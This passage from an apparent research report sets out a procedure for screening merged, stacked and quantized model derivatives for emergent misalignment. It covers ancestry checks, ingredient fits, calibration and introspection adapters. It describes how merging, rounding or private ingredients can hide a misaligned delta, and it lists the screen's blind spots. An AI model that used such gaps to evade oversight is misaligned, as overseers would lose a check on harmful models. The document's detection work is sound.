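Domingues and colleagues found that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour can misbehave in very different ways. A comparison across precisions would therefore need to report ability, the number of incoherent answers and the kinds of bad answers as well as the rate. The rest of the design could follow the panda experiment, which put harmless fine-tunes through the same rounding and subtracted their results.

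Merged models would be especially worth including, because broad misalignment fell steeply in Zhou and Rodolà's merges as the harmful delta shrank. If rounding changed the delta's effect even moderately, a partly diluted merge could be clearly misaligned in one 4-bit file and appear almost harmless in another.

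## How a screen should treat each kind of derivative

The same cosine or norm can mean different things in a fine-tune, a merge and a 4-bit copy, so a screener has to work out which kind of derivative a file is before interpreting any measurement. The table sets out a procedure step by step. Researchers have tested several parts of it, mostly on ordinary models, but no known study has tested the whole procedure.

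| Step | Reason | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the file type, claimed parents and any merge recipe | They narrow the search for ancestors | Routine, but often missing |
| 2. Check the claimed ancestry against the weights | Subtracting the wrong ancestor can hide a harmful delta or imitate one | Tested on ordinary models |
| 3. Choose a comparison that suits the type | Each operation distorts a delta differently | Partly tested, but not on misaligned merges, stacks or quantized copies |
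| 4. Set thresholds on models that went through the same operation | Merging, stacking and rounding all move scores | Tested for one harmless trait under quantization; otherwise inferred |
| 5. Put broad and narrow questions to the exact file | Signatures predict behaviour poorly | Tested separately on merges and quantized copies |
| 6. Allow an "undetermined" result | Some files lack a usable reference | Tested for ancestry only |

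### Recovering the ancestry

An adapter's configuration file names its base model, and a *mergekit* recipe lists the models merged and the weight given to each, but uploaders often leave this information out. Hugging Face doesn't verify the field that names a model's parent, and *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier count in which over 60% of models had no documented parent.

Merges are hard to record in family trees because they have more than one parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), an early work on reconstructing family trees from weights, assumes that each model has one parent. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) kept only the most downloaded parent of each merge. This avoids counting a merge several times, but a screen should cover every parent, because the harmful one may be the least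 downloaded.

The next step is to compare the file's weights with those of possible ancestors. Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that samples the same positions in every model, so it reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-weight model. They tested it on 13 public models whose makers had documented the parent. It ranked the right parent first every time, and none of 107 comparisons between unrelated models reached the threshold for reporting a match. The tool also reads GGUF files, and a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with its 16-bit parent and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

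Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, also separated descendants from unrelated models without error, in tests on small networks and GPT-2. The descendants included quantized copies and models with a merged adapter. Distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs, scored as unrelated. That is correct as far as their weights go, but a distilled model can still have picked up its teacher's behaviour.

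A close match identifies a file's parent model but doesn't show that the file is an unchanged copy. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool labelled one fine-tune of Llama 2 a quantized copy because its cosine similarity with the base was 0.9998. At 4 bits or fewer, the tool can't tell a quantized base from a light fine-tune. A screen that skipped every file labelled "copy" would therefore skip some fine-tunes.

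These scores show that two models are related but not which came first. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, determine the order using a third model from the same family, the witness. The deltas from a base model to two separate fine-tunes are nearly orthogonal. The deltas from one fine-tune to the base and to the other fine-tune partly align, because both include the change back towards the base. If the two deltas from the base are orthogonal and equal in norm, the cosine is 0 when measured from the base and 0.71 when measured from a fine-tune, so the rule picks the model with the lower cosine as the parent. It matched the ancestry declared by uploaders in 95.3% of parent-child decisions across 16 families of language models.

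A merge can reverse the rule's answer if the witness is one of the models that were merged. For an equal merge of two such fine-tunes, the cosine is 0.71 from the base and 0 from the merge, so the rule would identify the merge as the base's parent. With an unrelated fine-tune as the witness, the cosines are 0 and 0.58, and the rule correctly identifies the base as the parent. These figures are calculated from the geometry alone, but they are a good reason to use several witnesses.

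An adapter file is harder to check because it contains only the delta, with no base weights to compare. A screener can check that the adapter's matrices fit the claimed base and that the combined model writes sensible text, but neither check proves that the developer used that base.

### Choosing the comparison

A screener should compare a quantized file with a matched reference, the base model quantized the same way, so that the base's own rounding error isn't mistaken for a delta. For a stack, the screener should first check each adapter separately, because summing them can hide a concentrated delta, and then check the whole stack to see whether one adapter overrides another.

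For a merge, the best comparison is a least-squares fit. Let M be the merged weights and Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on the deltas of the known ingredients. The fit finds the numbers α₁, α₂, … that minimise

‖(M − W₀) − α₁Δ₁ − α₂Δ₂ − …‖²

The fitted coefficients estimate how much of each delta the file contains. An equal average of two orthogonal deltas gives 0.5 and 0.5, while a full-strength stack of the same two gives 1 and 1. The fit therefore distinguishes the average from the stack, even though both have the same cosine with a harmful delta.

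Subtracting the base first is essential because fine-tunes of one base have nearly identical weights, so a regression on the full weights gives almost arbitrary results. Their deltas, the differences from the base, are usually close to orthogonal, which makes the fit stable. Bin Adil and Aamir achieve the same thing by requiring the coefficients of all the models, including the base, to sum to one.

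The fit was tested on two merges with published *mergekit* recipes. One was a SLERP merge of two Mistral fine-tunes, with a mixing weight that varied by layer. For the attention matrices, the fitted weights had a correlation of 0.999 with the published ones. The other merge combined three fine-tunes with DARE and TIES at weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the fit gave 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

The second result is encouraging because DARE and TIES change individual entries heavily. However, the deltas of two of the three ingredients had a correlation of 0.987, so the data could barely separate their shares. The fit also left a large remainder, and the tool labelled the file "ambiguous" even though the fitted weights were accurate. Neither merge had a misaligned ingredient.

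### When an ingredient is missing or private

A fit can use only the ingredients that the screener has. Suppose a file is an equal merge of a known harmless delta Δ₁ and a private delta Δ₂, which have equal norms and are orthogonal. Fitting Δ₁ alone gives α₁ = 0.5 and leaves

(M − W₀) − 0.5Δ₁ = 0.5Δ₂

The remainder is the private delta, Δ₂, at half strength, and the screener can examine it like any other suspect delta. If Δ₂ closely resembles a known misaligned delta, removing Δ₁ raises the cosine with that delta from about 0.71 to about 1. A fit can help even when the screener has no copy of the harmful ingredient and has never examined it.

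When the deltas overlap, the fit attributes part of the private delta to the known one. With a cosine of 0.3 between them, α₁ rises from 0.5 to 0.65, although the remainder still has a cosine of 0.95 with Δ₂. The error can be much worse when the missing model is the true parent. Bin Adil and Aamir tested AlphaMonarch-7B, a fine-tune of a merge. When its parent was on the list, the fit gave the parent a weight of 1.000. When only earlier ancestors were on the list, the fit gave one of them a weight of 0.44, which reflects shared ancestry rather than how the model was made.

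A large remainder doesn't prove a private ingredient was used. Further training after the merge also leaves a remainder, as does noise from DARE or rounding. An ordinary fine-tune can also look slightly like a merge, because adding another candidate nearly always improves the fit a little. Bin Adil and Aamir measure how much of the error left by the best single candidate disappears when they use several. An exact merge scores close to 1, a merge with later fine-tuning about 0.4 and an ordinary sibling fine-tune about 0.25. They call a file a merge only at 0.30 or above, which leaves little room for error.

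Quantization makes private ingredients especially hard to find. It preserves a delta's projection on average, so the fitted weights should stay roughly right in a 4-bit merge. But the remainder would be mostly rounding error, and a private delta could be lost in it. An activation scan is more useful here because it needs the common base but none of the ingredients.

### Calibrating on transformed models

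Calibration should begin with known misaligned adapters, such as the public ones trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and harmless adapters trained on good advice about the same topics. If the topics differed, a threshold might detect the topic instead of the bad advice. The screener then merges, stacks or quantizes both groups in the same way as the derivative being screened, using the same merge rule over a range of mixing weights, the same stack weights or the same quantizer, and sets a threshold for each type of derivative.

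Syed's comparison of insecure with secure code is a simple calibration for single fine-tunes, although it included only one harmless adapter. Masud and Shefa ran harmless control models through every quantizer they tested. Nobody appears to have calibrated a screen on merges or stacks of misaligned adapters.

The labels used to train the screen must be based on how a derivative behaves after merging, quantization or stacking. A misaligned adapter merged equally with a benign one can lose nearly all its broad misalignment, so labelling the result misaligned because of one parent would train the screen to flag harmless files. Narrow harm fades more slowly and needs a separate label.

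Calibrating for a low false-alarm rate takes many harmless models. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among n harmless models. A new harmless model from the same population has a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring higher, so a false-alarm rate of 5% takes 19 models and a rate of 1% takes 99. With 19 models, using ten separate scores could raise the rate to as much as 50%. Zhong and Raghunathan derive a similar bound for monitoring prompts. With an upper and a lower limit on each of t directions, the false-alarm rate after n harmless samples is at most about 2t/n.

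These numbers apply to each type of derivative separately. They also depend on the calibration models resembling the models people upload, which is doubtful for community merges with long and partly unknown histories.

### How often a flag is right

Even a well-calibrated screen can produce mostly false alarms if misaligned models are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 models are misaligned, that the screen detects 90% of them, and that it flags 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 90 misaligned models and 495 harmless ones, so

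90 / (90 + 495) = 15%

of its flags are right. If merging dilutes the signature and halves the detection rate, the screen flags only 45 misaligned models. The false alarms stay at 495, so 8% of flags are right. The prevalence of 1% is invented, since nobody knows the real figure.

Lowering the threshold would catch more of the diluted models but may also produce far more false alarms. If the scores of harmless and misaligned models both follow bell curves with the same spread, the original rates require the misaligned average to be 2.93 standard deviations above the harmless one. If detection halves at the same threshold, that gap has shrunk to 1.52. To catch 90% again, the screener would have to lower the threshold from 1.64 standard deviations above the harmless average to 0.24, which would flag 41% of harmless models. There would be about 4,020 false alarms, and only 2% of flags would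 be correct.

A lower threshold works much better if merging also shrinks the scores of harmless models. If merging halved every score in both groups, halving the threshold would restore the original rates. The norm of a delta shrinks in roughly this proportional way when similar models are averaged. A shift along a misalignment direction may not, because much of the variation among harmless models could come from the test text or from rounding. Calibration on merged models would show which case applies.

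A second test can make flags much more reliable. If behavioural tests also caught 90% of misaligned models and wrongly failed 5% of harmless ones, they would confirm 81 of the 90 correct flags and about 25 of the 495 false ones. About 77% of the confirmed flags would be right. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated errors, which is optimistic for diluted merges, where both the signature and the behaviour may be faint. Testing only flagged models would also miss the 10 misaligned models that the scan did not flag, so popular models should get behavioural tests whatever their scan score.

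### Testing the file people will use

Behavioural tests have to run on the exact file that people will download, with the same prompt format and settings. Masud and Shefa recommend this for quantized models because the behaviour they studied shifted so much at 4 bits. The same reasoning applies to stacked adapters. Users can switch on five adapters in 31 combinations, so a tester should at least cover the combinations and weights that the application uses.

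General questions alone could miss narrow harm that survived a merge. Zhou and Rodolà wrote narrow questions for their financial adapters and fixed the whole set before generating any answers, so the results could not influence their choice of questions. They also point out that medical questions would be unsuitable for a financial adapter, because those questions would measure how far its misbehaviour had spread beyond finance.

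A tester therefore needs to know the domain each model in the merge was fine-tuned on. If the model card doesn't say, the average activation shift on ordinary text might reveal it, as it did for single fine-tunes, though this is untested on merges. Direct factual questions, such as questions about drug doses, would test the answers users rely on most. The test also needs some harmful requests, because a merged model can stop refusing them without becoming emergently misaligned.

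A clean result means little unless the screen collects enough answers. If none of n independent answers is bad, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, so ruling out a rate of one bad answer in 50 takes about 150 answers. Repeated answers to eight questions are weaker evidence than answers to 150 different questions. Results also vary between runs. When Syed put the same 115 prompts to the same fine-tuned models twice, the number of bad answers fell from 76 to 70 for the Qwen model and rose from 72 to 83 for the Llama model.

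### Training a model to describe its own changes

A less demanding first check would be to ask a model how fine-tuning changed it. An introspection adapter is an extra adapter that enables models to answer this question. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) tested one on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with deliberately hidden behaviours, and it identified those behaviours better than every other method compared.

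Few uploaders implant a behaviour on purpose, so Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues studied unintended side effects in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026). They collected 213 adapter-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B-it from Hugging Face. Each model answered 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and a judge scored its compliance from 1 to 5. The researchers compared each category's average with the base model's, then trained introspection adapters to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither.

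Their own design, the Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter (DAIA), processes the base model's output and the fine-tuning adapter's output separately in each layer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about the direction of the change. The last column is the score from always giving the most common answer in the training data.

| Models and categories in the test | Base model | DAIA | Ordinary introspection adapter | Simple classifier | Most common answer |
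|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | Qwen | 72.6 | 71.6 | 66.4 | 64.6 |
| New models, familiar categories | Gemma | 60.6 | 52.7 | 50.9 | 53.7 |
| Familiar models, new categories | Qwen | 66.9 | 62.1 | 64.8 | 43.7 |
| Familiar models, new categories | Gemma | 61.2 | 60.9 | 64.7 | 45.0 |
| New models, new categories | Qwen | 56.3 | 47.0 | 45.0 | 48.4 |
| New models, new categories | Gemma | 51.9 | 43.6 | 47.1 | 51.0 |

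A screen will mostly be used on new models, where an introspection adapter classifies only modestly better than always giving the same answer and, for Gemma in new categories, almost no better. The simple classifier, which reads the model's activations, often does nearly as well or better. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that classification alone doesn't establish a clear practical advantage for introspection, but an introspection adapter can also describe in words what changed. Those descriptions were much better than the ones the fine-tuned models produced without an adapter.

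DAIA needs W₀x and BAx as separate outputs, but a merged file provides only their sum, (W₀ + BA)x. When Yoshida and colleagues gave DAIA this sum instead, its score on a harder version of the task, with five possible answers, fell from 32.5 to 17.5 out of 100. This is the closest available evidence of how DAIA would perform on a merged file.

If the base model is known, subtracting its weights W₀ from the merged weights would recover the adapter's update BA when a single adapter was folded in, but not from an averaged merge or a 4-bit file. Nobody appears to have tried DAIA on any of these. Ordinary introspection adapters don't need BA separated from W₀, so they could run on a merged file, but on new models in new categories they did worse than always giving the most common answer.

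Because Yoshida and colleagues measured only compliance with harmful requests, a report that a model has become safer would not rule out emergent misalignment.

### Undetermined results and treatment by type

A screen that must call every file safe or unsafe will guess when it lacks a usable reference. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports a match only at a probability of 0.90 or more and labels results between 0.50 and 0.90 unresolved. It also gives no firm verdict on GPTQ and AWQ files, because it can't read their packed weights. A misalignment screen could likewise return "undetermined" if the base is unknown, if a fit leaves a large unexplained remainder, or if no one has calibrated the screen on that type of file. It should include the reason with the result, so that a host can ask the uploader for the missing recipe or ingredient.

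Passing the behavioural tests is useful information about an undetermined file, but it doesn't clarify the file's ancestry. Failing them is enough to flag a file, whatever its weights look like.

The table gives the treatment for each type of derivative. If a file has gone through several operations, the screen should treat the most recent one first and work backward. For a 4-bit merge, it should subtract a base quantized in the same way and then fit the ingredients.

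| Derivative | Likely distortion | Right comparison | Remaining blind spot | Status of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | Scores vary with rank and scaling | BA with its scaling factor; activations of its base | The base may itself be misaligned | Tested on misaligned adapters |
| Adapter folded into a base | Rank and scaling are no longer listed | Most recent trusted ancestor | A large harmless delta can mask a small harmful one | Subtraction is exact apart from rounding; screening untested |
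| Averaged merge | The harmful delta shrinks and mixes with others | Fit on known ingredients, then a check of the remainder | Private ingredients; narrow harm without broad misalignment | Fit tested on ordinary merges; check of the remainder inferred |
| TIES or DARE merge | Altered norm and weaker match with the harmful delta | The same fit, with thresholds for that rule | Noise can look like a private ingredient | Fit tested on one ordinary merge |
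| Stack | Larger norm; less concentrated delta | Each adapter, then the whole at the weights in use | Untested combinations; harm that no adapter shows alone | Inferred |
| Quantized copy | Rounding error swamps the delta | Base quantized in the same way | Behaviour can change while the signature stays stable | Tested on a harmless preference |
| Quantized merge | Dilution and rounding error together | Quantized base, then a fit | A private delta can be lost in the rounding error | Inferred |
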